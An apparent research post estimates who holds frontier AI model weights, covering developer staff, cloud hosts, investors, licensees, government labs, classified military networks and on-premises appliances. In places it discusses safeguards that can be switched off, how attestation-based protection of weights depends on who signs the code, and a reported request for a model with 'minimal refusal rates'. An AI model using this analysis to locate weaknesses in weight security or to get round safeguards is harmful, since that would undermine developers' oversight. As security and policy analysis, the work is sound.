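It is less clear how far unrestricted use extends beyond those teams. Anthropic's recommendation about less restricted internal tools suggests that such tools exist at some companies. RAND recommended that sufficiently capable models have no separate interface that bypasses the limits and monitoring. A developer that followed this advice strictly would give very few employees unrestricted use, but the restrictions might hinder its own safety and security researchers.

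Outsiders get some information about internal use. Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally. Buck and Anders also point to California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. But a company could comply without saying how many employees use a model or which safeguards they can turn off.

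Buck and Anders expect the gap between internal and public models to widen if one company gets well ahead of its competitors, since it would face less pressure to release its best models. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be an early example.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The table gives estimates for Anthropic's employees. The low and middle figures for possession use RAND's limits because those are the most specific numbers available, although Anthropic may not follow them.

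| Kind of holding | Estimate | Employees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Low | 20 | Only people who can copy the weights count, and Anthropic keeps to RAND's limit for them |
| Possession | Middle | 170 | Everyone who can copy the weights, read them or run code on them counts; Anthropic keeps to all three of RAND's limits, and the groups do not overlap |
| Possession | High | 3,000 | Every technical employee can request access and expect to get it |
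| Unrestricted use | Low | 170 | Only the people in the middle estimate for possession can avoid the public safeguards |
| Unrestricted use | Middle | 3,000 | Every technical employee can use a version with some safeguards off, and nobody else can |
| Unrestricted use | High | 5,300 | Every employee can use such a version |

The number of staff who possess the model is probably closer to 170 than to either extreme. That is more than the 50 to 100 people Habryka expected, but it fits Anthropic's 2025 statement that relatively few employees might be capable of theft. The estimate of 170 is more likely to be too low than too high, and a few hundred would not be surprising. Some of RAND's experts doubted that very short lists were feasible, and Anthropic has more than five times as many employees as it had at the end of 2024.

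The middle figure for unrestricted use is little better than a guess. If only the teams that build, test and secure the models can turn safeguards off, the number could easily be in the hundreds. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's high figure would be about 6,500. Its low figures would be the same, because RAND's limits do not depend on a company's size.

None of these numbers include contractors. Counting them would probably add few people who possess the model, if Anthropic's controls work as it describes. It could add many more who have unrestricted use of it. During the eleven-month lapse in the biological filters on contractors' conversations, even 5,300 may have been too low.

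## Cloud companies and investors

Anthropic can vet its own employees, restrict what they see and dismiss them, but it has no such power over the staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude through their cloud platforms. These platforms brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The three companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it and compete with it.

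Under the reach view, any company that hosts the model is a holder. Under the permission view, each cloud company must be assessed separately, because the three handle the weights differently. Microsoft sells Claude Fable 5.1 on a platform where it does not host the model.

### How Amazon Bedrock stores a model

Amazon Bedrock is a service that sells access to models from many developers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, runs it. According to AWS's *Data protection*, part of the service's technical documentation, a model gets onto Bedrock in this way:

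1. The developer delivers the model to AWS.
2. Bedrock makes a "deep copy", meaning a complete and independent one, in a special deployment account.
3. AWS keeps one such account per developer in every region where Bedrock operates. (A region is a group of data centers in one part of the world.)
4. Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developer has no access to them.

AWS writes that it copies the developer's "inference and training software" and doesn't mention weights in that passage. But the software can't generate output without the weights, and AWS refers elsewhere to the Bedrock services that handle them, so it is safe to assume that the delivery includes them.

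AWS locks model developers out for the benefit of its customers. A bank that uses Claude on Bedrock, for example, may not want Anthropic to read its prompts, and Anthropic cannot read them without access to the account. Securosis (2026), a security research firm, complained that this separation weakened in June 2026, when AWS launched Claude Fable 5 with an opt-in to data retention. Retaining some customer data, however, does not give Anthropic control over the copy of its model.

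Because of the lockout, Anthropic can't log in to check on its own weights. Once it has delivered a model, it depends on Amazon's controls and on whatever inspections its contract allows.

Amazon's position does not quite fit the definition of custody, which excludes permission to copy. Amazon makes copies of the model to deploy it, so it must have permission to copy it at least for that purpose. It therefore belongs on the permission view's list as an organization, even if none of its employees is allowed to open the files. Whether it also possesses the model depends on whether anyone at Amazon can read the copy.

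### Google, Microsoft and the resellers

Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, but Anthropic operates Claude there itself and offers customers two versions of the service, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. One version runs on machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Azure's infrastructure handles everything in this version from receiving the request to the calculation on the chips. Microsoft therefore has custody of these models, although Anthropic runs the software.

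The other version runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. According to Microsoft's support pages, Microsoft manages the billing and the address to which customers send requests, and Anthropic does the rest, so Microsoft doesn't need a copy of the weights for this version.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are available only in the second version, because Azure hosts only some models from Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. Microsoft's platform is therefore a reseller in the running example. But Anthropic rents much of its computing power, some of it from Microsoft, so "Anthropic infrastructure" may include buildings or machines that Microsoft owns.

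Google very probably has custody of Fable 5.1 too. It sells Claude through its cloud platform and supplies chips on which Anthropic runs its models, and Anthropic's February 2026 inventory also listed its main commercial models on Google's service. Google markets the Claude models on its platform as managed services, which suggests that its own staff keep them running, as Amazon's do. It is less clear who makes the copies and whether Anthropic can enter the accounts that contain them.

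Many other companies offer Claude without hosting it. Portkey sells a single interface to many AI services, and its *Amazon Bedrock Mantle* explains how Portkey routes customers' requests to Bedrock. LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle* describes a similar tool that can reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's restricted models. The customer has to supply Amazon credentials, so the tool gives nobody new access.

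A reseller, unlike a host, sells access to a model that runs on another company's machines. It may see prompts and answers, which matters a great deal to its customers, but it never receives the weights and so cannot leak them. Counting resellers would add a large and constantly changing number of companies to the list without adding any copies of the weights.

### What a list of regions shows

Cloud companies publish lists of the regions where customers can buy each model. The number of regions listed for Fable 5.1, excluding the separate clouds for classified government work, may not match the number of places with a copy. Habryka relied on such lists when he argued that the weights were in many ordinary data centers.

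Microsoft's platform is the clearest counterexample. Customers choose an Azure region when setting up an account, but the model need not run in that region. In April 2026, five months after the hosting deal that had worried Habryka, a customer asked about this on Microsoft's support forum. Rajeswari (2026), a forum moderator, replied that even if the customer chose Sweden Central or Germany West Central, the model did not yet run entirely within Microsoft's data centers, because Anthropic managed the machines it ran on.

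Microsoft has since added Azure hosting for some models, with an option to keep processing inside the United States. InfoQ (2026) reports that there was still no European equivalent in July, and quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, bans Claude on Foundry for this reason. Fable 5.1 lacks even the American option, because Anthropic offers it on Foundry only with "Global" scope, which means that requests may go anywhere. Foundry's listings for Fable 5.1 are therefore not evidence of any regional copies.

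The lists are better evidence on Amazon's platform, since AWS keeps an account for Anthropic in every Bedrock region. But the account is for the developer rather than for a particular model, so Anthropic's account in a small region might contain only an older Claude model. Amazon also sells some models through cross-region inference, in which a customer sends a request to one region and a machine in another may answer it. This lets Amazon offer a model where it has too few suitable chips.

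Suppose Brightwater, the invented data center company, lists Alder's newest model in 20 regions. It has 20 accounts for Alder but runs this model in only four of them, and sends requests from the other 16 regions to those four. If each of the four regions has 50 groups of chips with the model loaded, there are 200 working copies. The right number could be 20, four or 200, depending on the question, but Brightwater is still only one host.

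The number of regions where Amazon or Google lists Fable 5.1 is a rough upper limit on the number of regions with a copy. The lower limit is one region for each company that hosts the model. A longer list may mean more places to defend, but it does not increase the number of organizations that hold the model.

### Whether hosts can read what they host

Cloud companies have a good reply to the reach view if their staff cannot read the weights on their machines. Confidential computing is the strongest basis for the claim that they cannot, and it normally works in several steps.

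When a machine starts up, a security chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. The chip signs the fingerprint, and the signed result, called an attestation, goes to a separate service that controls the decryption key. If the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved software, the service releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory. If somebody has altered the software, for example by adding a function that writes the weights to a disk, the fingerprint doesn't match and the service withholds the key.

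Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference, which means running a model in this way, recommends such a chain. The weights should stay encrypted until they reach an environment that has proved what software it runs. According to Habryka, most of the paper's measures were not standard practice in data centers.

Amazon had been making related claims for some time about the Nitro System, the server design that came up in the dispute with Habryka. AWSInsider (2024) reported Amazon's statement that Nitro also protected data on AI chips from Amazon staff. Amazon listed model weights among the things an operator must not be able to access.

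Nitro protects a customer who rents a machine against the company that supplies it. If Anthropic rents the machine, Nitro protects Anthropic's weights from Amazon's staff. On Bedrock, however, Amazon's own team owns the account, and an account's owner can ordinarily log in to its machines. The Nitro claim therefore doesn't establish whether Bedrock's staff can read the weights.

Mantle, the newer software that runs models on Bedrock, closes much of this gap. Amazon launched it in 2025 and described its security design that December. On AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog, Amazon says the design eliminates any technical means for its operators to access customer data. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Amazon left out the usual remote login tools, so operators manage the system through automated procedures. Every software update needs a valid signature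 before it can run, and the services that handle model weights must also produce attestations from a security chip. All models on Bedrock now run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

The explicit promise of no access covers customer data, such as prompts and answers. Amazon is less specific about weights. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but does not say whom it protects them from. The same measures probably protect the weights from ordinary operators, who would struggle to copy anything from a machine they cannot log in to.

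They offer less protection against Amazon itself. An attestation proves that a machine runs approved software, so the protection depends on who approves it. If Amazon alone approves and signs the updates, its management could order a version that copies the weights out, and the machine would correctly attest that it was running approved code. Anthropic could block this if it controlled the decryption key and checked each version before releasing the key. Amazon's description of Mantle does not mention such a role for developers.

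The independent evidence also predates Mantle. A presentation by AWS (2026) lists a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC examined the claims about Nitro. This is presumably the review that a commenter cited against Habryka. According to the presentation, the attestation feature that Mantle uses dates from 2025, so NCC cannot have examined that feature or Mantle. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a review of Mantle.

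If Amazon's claims are true, a count under the reach view should exclude most of the company's technicians, who can touch the machines but cannot get readable weights from them. It should still include the engineers who write, approve and sign Mantle's software, and anyone with the skill and opportunity to attack the hardware. That might be hundreds of people rather than thousands, though Amazon has published no figure. The claims are probably sound about individual employees, because Amazon's entire cloud business depends on customers believing them. They are much weaker evidence that Amazon could not take the weights if its leaders decided to.

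### Rented data centers and leased chips

Mantle covers only Bedrock. Anthropic also trains its models and serves its own customers on rented machines, which spreads the weights further. For example, Amazon's Rainier data center campus is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing shows that the company has many suppliers. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports minimum commitments of about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, running into the 2030s. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based computing from SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, quotes a press report of up to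 $86 billion more in spending on Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

That makes six suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* also counts six partners, with more than $500 billion between them, though it names only three and may be counting somewhat different companies.

SpaceXAI stands out on the list because a competitor would be running machines that process Anthropic's work. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus as showing that an earlier version of the deal covered two data center clusters. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects all the capacity by December 2026, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. The number of companies with custody of the weights could therefore fall as well as rise. When such a contract ends, Anthropic has to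 make sure that no weights remain on the supplier's disks.

None of these contracts proves that a particular model is on a particular supplier's machines. Anthropic might use one cluster to train new models, another to serve Fable 5.1 and a third for small experiments. The training cluster would also hold weights, but they might be those of an unfinished model. A company with a rental contract is therefore only a possible custodian until there is evidence of what its machines are used for.

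The chips may belong to yet another company. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. It will accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of rent, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a possibly related deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been raising about $36 billion in debt. A company set up for the purpose uses the money to buy Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic.

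Owning a chip gives the owner no more access to the weights than a leasing company has to the cockpit of an airliner it owns. A lender that repossessed the chips would not get the weights with them either, since the chips' working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. (The disks in the same building would need more care.)

| Company | What it does for Anthropic | Grade of holding for Fable 5.1 |
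|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Runs Claude on Bedrock and rents out machines | Custody, with permission to copy for Bedrock |
| Google | Sells Claude on its platform and rents out machines | Custody, very probably |
| Microsoft | Resells Fable 5.1 and rents out machines | Possible custody, through the rented machines only |
| SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda | Rent out machines | Possible custody |
| Broadcom and the chip-leasing company | Own leased chips | None from ownership alone |
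| Portkey, LiteLLM and similar services | Pass on requests | None |

So two to six outside companies have custody of Fable 5.1 through commercial hosting and rental. There is no good evidence that any of them possesses it, though for Amazon and Google that assessment depends heavily on security claims that outsiders can't fully check.

Microsoft was once OpenAI's only large cloud supplier, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst of the company, reports that OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud as well. In February 2026, OpenAI made AWS the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. At least three outside companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) may therefore hold OpenAI's models.

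### What shareholders get

Owning shares in a developer doesn't give an investor a right to its model weights, because the weights belong to the company. An investor with enough votes might be able to install managers who would hand over the weights, but Anthropic's largest corporate investors have very little formal power to do this.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Mint reports that Amazon has no director or observer on its board. Google also receives non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such shares belong mainly to strategic business partners and generally become voting shares only when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A company that Anthropic's founders control has 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

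The size of the stakes makes little difference under these rules. The financing agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its cap, according to Zinner. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report, gives expected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google after the listing. Amazon's expected stake exceeds its cap, so the company has presumably waived it, unless the two percentages are based on different share counts. Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting all its remaining notes, but it would still have no vote.

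Sostav also reports that Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and that Microsoft, Broadcom and several other chip companies agreed to buy less. On the available evidence, Nvidia holds Anthropic's stock but not its model. Nvidia designs many of the chips that run Claude, but neither selling chips nor buying shares gives it access to what is on the chips.

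An investor's contracts could still give it a separate licence. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. As Rijo describes them, these agreements tie the investors' money to things such as the delivery of computing capacity and Anthropic's revenue. He mentions no right to receive the weights, even in a bankruptcy.

Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, but the rule it relied on lets a company withhold only information that is not material to investors. A right to copy Anthropic's most valuable asset would surely be material, so the redacted passages are unlikely to contain such a licence.

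The missing hosting contracts are a bigger gap. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes office leases, a chip lease and pay plans, but no agreement under which Amazon or Google hosts Claude. Those contracts would show what each host may do with its copies and whether Anthropic can inspect them.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has a much stronger claim to OpenAI's models than Amazon or Google appears to have to Claude. An agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft would keep these rights after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work), subject to safety measures.

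Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were to end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first. This research meant OpenAI's confidential development methods and the models it intended only for internal use. The companies specified that it excluded model architecture, weights, and the code for running and retraining models, and that Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. The longer licence therefore covered nearly everything needed to run a model independently.

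Microsoft and OpenAI amended the deal in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* both state that Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but that the licence is no longer exclusive. According to index.vn, the earlier agreement gave Microsoft exclusivity until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company, though Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner.

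Microsoft also owns 27% of OpenAI, as The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports, but a count should depend on its licence, which would give it a right to the weights even if it owned no shares. Without the licence, Microsoft would be a large shareholder that also hosts the model, much like Amazon with Anthropic.

Microsoft probably possesses at least some of OpenAI's models, and the permission view should count it. Its licence alone does not prove that it has received readable files, but it has long sold the models through an Azure service that it operates itself, so it has both the right to use the weights and the machines they run on. Corvane, the invented drug company, differs because it has a licence but no copy.

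The end of exclusivity could add licensees. PPC Land notes that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft. Amazon would be an obvious candidate, since it said in February that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. However, the terms that Directions on Microsoft describes cover distribution and chips, and there is no sign that Amazon has a licence to the weights.

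Microsoft's licence may also end after 2032, and with it the right to run the models it has received. The copies would still work, so OpenAI could demand that Microsoft delete them, but it would have to trust Microsoft to find and delete every one, although by then the models of 2026 will probably be worth very little.

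## Copies at government sites and on customers' own machines

Some copies of closed models run outside both the developer's systems and the commercial cloud. Governments run them on isolated networks, and some companies run them in their own buildings. The customer then decides how much the developer can see of what happens to a copy, and the developer may not be able to take the copy back.

There is no public sign that anyone has Claude Fable 5.1 at a government site or on a customer's own machines. The nearest well-documented case is OpenAI's o3, which runs on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It was a frontier model when the laboratory received it, but it is well behind the frontier today.

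### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. All three laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons.

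OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a plan to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model". Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* also describes a joint deployment, but neither account explains Microsoft's role. That role hardly affects a count of who holds the models, because Microsoft already has a licence to them.

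Keating (2026) reports in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and the weights of o3 in several locked metal briefcases. A model easily fits in a briefcase, since even Llama 3.1 405B fits on one portable drive. Carrying the files also meant that nobody could intercept them on a network. But the locks and guards protected the weights only during the journey. Since then, the copy's safety has depended on the laboratory's own security.

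The sources differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. Vox gives August 2025. In Keating's account, scientists first used the system for many kinds of research, and the laboratory then moved it for weapons work. But on August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that Venado was now running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year", which suggests that the move came first, and perhaps well before August. NNSA (2025) used the same phrase in its version of the announcement. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025) still described the installation as a future event on June 11, after the briefcases had supposedly arrived, but it mostly repeats the January announcement and may have been out of date.

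A move in early August would just about fit both main accounts. The order matters more than the month because, if Keating is right, o3's weights spent up to three months on a less protected network, while the laboratory's order would mean they may have been protected by the classified network's defences from the start.

Los Alamos more likely possesses o3 than merely has custody of it. The laboratory runs the machine that holds the files, on a network that OpenAI cannot reach from outside. Neither organization has described any technical barrier that would stop the machine's administrators from reading the files. OpenAI may have set up confidential computing, but without it the administrators can probably read and copy the weights, whatever the agreement allows.

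It is also slightly unclear which organization holds the model. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, so the people with direct access to the machine mostly work for a private company. Counting the laboratory as a single holder seems reasonable, because the contractor and the agency share one copy at one site.

Researchers at Livermore and Sandia can use o3 on Venado without their laboratories having the files. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a different arrangement, for a model that the three laboratories trained themselves. Each laboratory trained the model on its own secret data and sent the updated weights to the other two, and software averaged the results before the next round. The laboratories signed a memorandum to permit these transfers, which left all three with the model's weights.

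Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. If each copy of o3 needed 12 of them, as the largest Llama model does with a related chip, Venado could run about 210 copies at once with no other work to do. Los Alamos also plans two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which NNSA (2026) says Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Keating reports that they were planned partly because Venado's move had cut off scientists whose research was not secret. More machines might mean more copies of OpenAI's models, but Los Alamos would still count as one holder.

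### Fifteen thousand scientists and a few administrators

The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists at the three laboratories planned to use the models. That number seems to come from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI wrote that the National Labs "host approximately 15,000 scientists" and did not forecast how many would use Venado. The US has 17 national laboratories, so the figure may not refer to these three. The figure is best treated as the size of the intended audience. There are surely far fewer actual users, since they need a security clearance and a reason to use the machine.

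The number of people who administer the copy is not public. A few dozen people could run Venado, secure it and load new models. RAND's limits on how many people may copy or directly handle a developer's weights are of the same order of magnitude.

Under the permission view, the Los Alamos copy adds perhaps a few dozen people to the count. Under the reach view, it also adds technicians who can touch the hardware. Under the use view, it might add thousands of people or none, depending on which safeguards came with the model. OpenAI's classifiers work on an isolated machine only if somebody installs them. For the laboratories' nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. That review applies to projects, so it would not stop a scientist on an approved project from asking a question that the public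 version would block.

### Models on classified military networks

Most models in secret government use run in a classified cloud, a set of data centers that a commercial provider keeps separate from its public ones. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades these systems by Impact Level (IL). According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), IL5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, IL6 for classified information and IL7 for top secret information.

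In 2024 Microsoft launched an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, on a government network without internet access, according to Bug's *Anthropicov špijunski AI krenuo s radom*, a Croatian report. That November Anthropic and the software company Palantir agreed to supply Claude to the government through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic later built separate models, Claude Gov, for classified work, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*. Because these models are custom, their weights probably differ from those of the public versions, so a count of who holds a public model should not automatically include those who hold Claude Gov.

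In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes (CDAO, 2025). At that time only Anthropic's Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified systems.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and reached agreements for classified use with xAI and OpenAI. On May 1 it announced deals with eight companies. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, these were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

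The eight companies supply three families of closed frontier models: Grok, OpenAI's models and Gemini. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are there mainly as cloud providers. Nvidia's Nemotron models have published weights, so someone with a military copy learns nothing they couldn't learn by downloading the model. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, as Senator Warren, a Democrat, pointed out in a letter to the Secretary of Defense (Warren, 2026).

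Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, military users had tried ChatGPT and Grok on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting data. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open models such as Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

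| Models | Evidence of military use | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Classified use through Palantir; the Pentagon reported in October 2026 that it had stopped | Amazon, under the original partnership |
| OpenAI's models | Agreement of February 2026; in use on Maven by September | A cloud provider that OpenAI has not named |
| Grok | Agreement of February 2026; in use on Maven by September | Not public |
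| Gemini | Agreement of May 2026; in Sankar's list in October | Not public |
| Nemotron | Agreement of May 2026; in Sankar's list in October | Not public, but anyone can download the weights |

OpenAI has described its arrangement in the most detail. It wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would deploy only in the cloud, run its own safeguards there, and not supply "guardrails off" models or copies for drones and other devices in the field. If so, the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models but does not possess them, and the cloud operator holds them. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, since Engadget reported at the time, in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government used.

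Users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, are closer to subscribers than to holders, so the platform doesn't add to the number of holders. More than 1.3 million people had used it by May, but it runs at IL5, and one official told Vincent that it had no programming interface and could not build agents.

### Has Claude left the Pentagon?

The Pentagon gave itself six months from February 27 to stop using Claude, and missed the deadline. On September 10 Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that work on Maven had moved months earlier. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, quotes an official who said that use had now ended. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before,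 including in operations against Iran. One said that employees had used the Mythos models throughout the dispute.

That last claim does not establish that Mythos 5.1 is on a classified network. The source did not specify which Mythos models or which systems, and some employees may have used the models over the internet. Anthropic released version 5.1 on September 1, when the Pentagon was already removing Claude, so a new installation on a classified network is unlikely.

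A copy of a model should count until someone deletes it, even if its use has ended. The Pentagon can stop sending requests to Claude while the weights remain on disks in Amazon's classified data centers, perhaps for other agencies. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes the department as having "ceased the use of Anthropic products", which does not establish that anybody deleted the weights. Amazon should stay on the list for the older models until there is evidence of deletion.

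### What a contract notice shows

A notice like the one of May 1 is good evidence that a company has permission to deploy something at a given level of secrecy, but poor evidence that a copy exists. The Pentagon named the eight companies, the two network levels and the standard of "lawful operational use", but not the models, the sums, the dates or the operators of the machines. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had authorization to run on the networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. Authorization now takes less than three months, down from 18 or longer, according to newer suppliers cited in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Some of the eight may therefore have had no copy in place for weeks or longer after the announcement.

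The headline sums are misleading too. OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million when the journalist Poulson checked for *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. He also found a $3.5 million contract to train US Cyber Command staff to use AI, which had attracted almost no attention although it was larger than the $2 million commitment.

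He attributes this partly to the legal form of the agreements. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the usual purchasing rules and do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the public spending website. Another federal database lists them, but since early 2026 readers have needed an account to see them. The databases can also contain false entries. A security researcher demonstrated this by inserting two invented subcontracts for OpenAI, worth a dollar each. Entries therefore need to be checked against other sources, and a missing entry is only weak evidence that no agreement exists.

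The contracts are more informative where they are public. Biddle (2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*) obtained more than 400 pages of them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages cover the four deals of 2025 and later amendments, and include one contract for OpenAI's classified deployment. The government heavily redacted many of the pages and had not yet produced the equivalent classified contracts for the other companies.

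Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that an amended contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had supplied one, many military users would have had nearly unrestricted use of it, which would matter a great deal for the use view. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final agreement does not contain it. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents he received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

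OpenAI's denial is probably true, since it is specific and fits the company's public description of the deal, but only the executed contract would settle it. Congress has also had trouble getting such documents. In July, Warren complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the eight agreements beyond the lawful-use standard, and she asked for the full text of each.

### Sealed appliances and self-hosted models

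Companies that want a model in their own building can buy one in two forms. Suppose Alder sells its model to two banks. The first gets a locked cabinet of servers. Its staff can send questions to the model, but the weights are encrypted and only the cabinet's protected hardware can use them. The second gets a folder of files, which it loads onto its own servers. The first bank has custody and the second has possession, although both might describe their model as "on-premises".

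Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs at a customer's own site and can work with no connection to the internet or to Google. Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025. It relies on confidential computing to protect both the customer's data and Google's weights, so the customer hosts the model but should not be able to read it. Google's launch announcement named five customers: three Singapore government agencies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, and Liquid C2, an African cloud and security business.

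Confidential computing has to withstand more in a sealed appliance than in a commercial data center. Google's guards and cameras protect the hardware in its own buildings from outsiders, but a customer with an appliance controls the building and could work on the machine for months with nobody watching. Most customers have no reason to try. The reach view would still include them all, since Habryka's worry about unlimited physical access applies to them at least as well as to Amazon.

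Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models and lets customers run some of its commercial ones on their own servers. Unless Mistral adds special protection, these customers can read and copy the weights. In 2024, an employee of an early customer leaked a Mistral model. Mistral's named customers include the banks BNP Paribas and HSBC and the French armed forces ministry.

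Cohere, a Canadian developer, also installs models inside customers' own systems. Its partners include Royal Bank of Canada and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. Cohere has published the weights of several of its main models for non-commercial research, so it hardly matters whether a customer keeps its copy of one of these secret. Customers buy the right to use the model commercially, along with software and support.

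| Product | What the customer receives | Can the customer read the weights? | Customers named here | At the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Sealed system | Not by design | 5 | The Gemini family is, but an installed version may lag behind |
| Mistral's self-hosted models | Model files to run on its own servers | Usually | 3 | No |
| Cohere's private deployments | Model and software on its own systems | Usually; some weights are public anyway | 2 | No |

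The real numbers of customers are certainly higher, because banks and ministries do not always disclose what they run. Still, it is fairly clear that the developers that hand over readable files are mostly behind the frontier and do so to compete with companies whose models are stronger. Google has a frontier model and ships it sealed. The main exception is Los Alamos, which apparently received a frontier model's weights, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has mentioned a seal.

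### Should governments control the weights themselves?

The dispute with Anthropic gave new force to the idea that a government should have its own copy of any model it depends on. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues for it roughly as follows:

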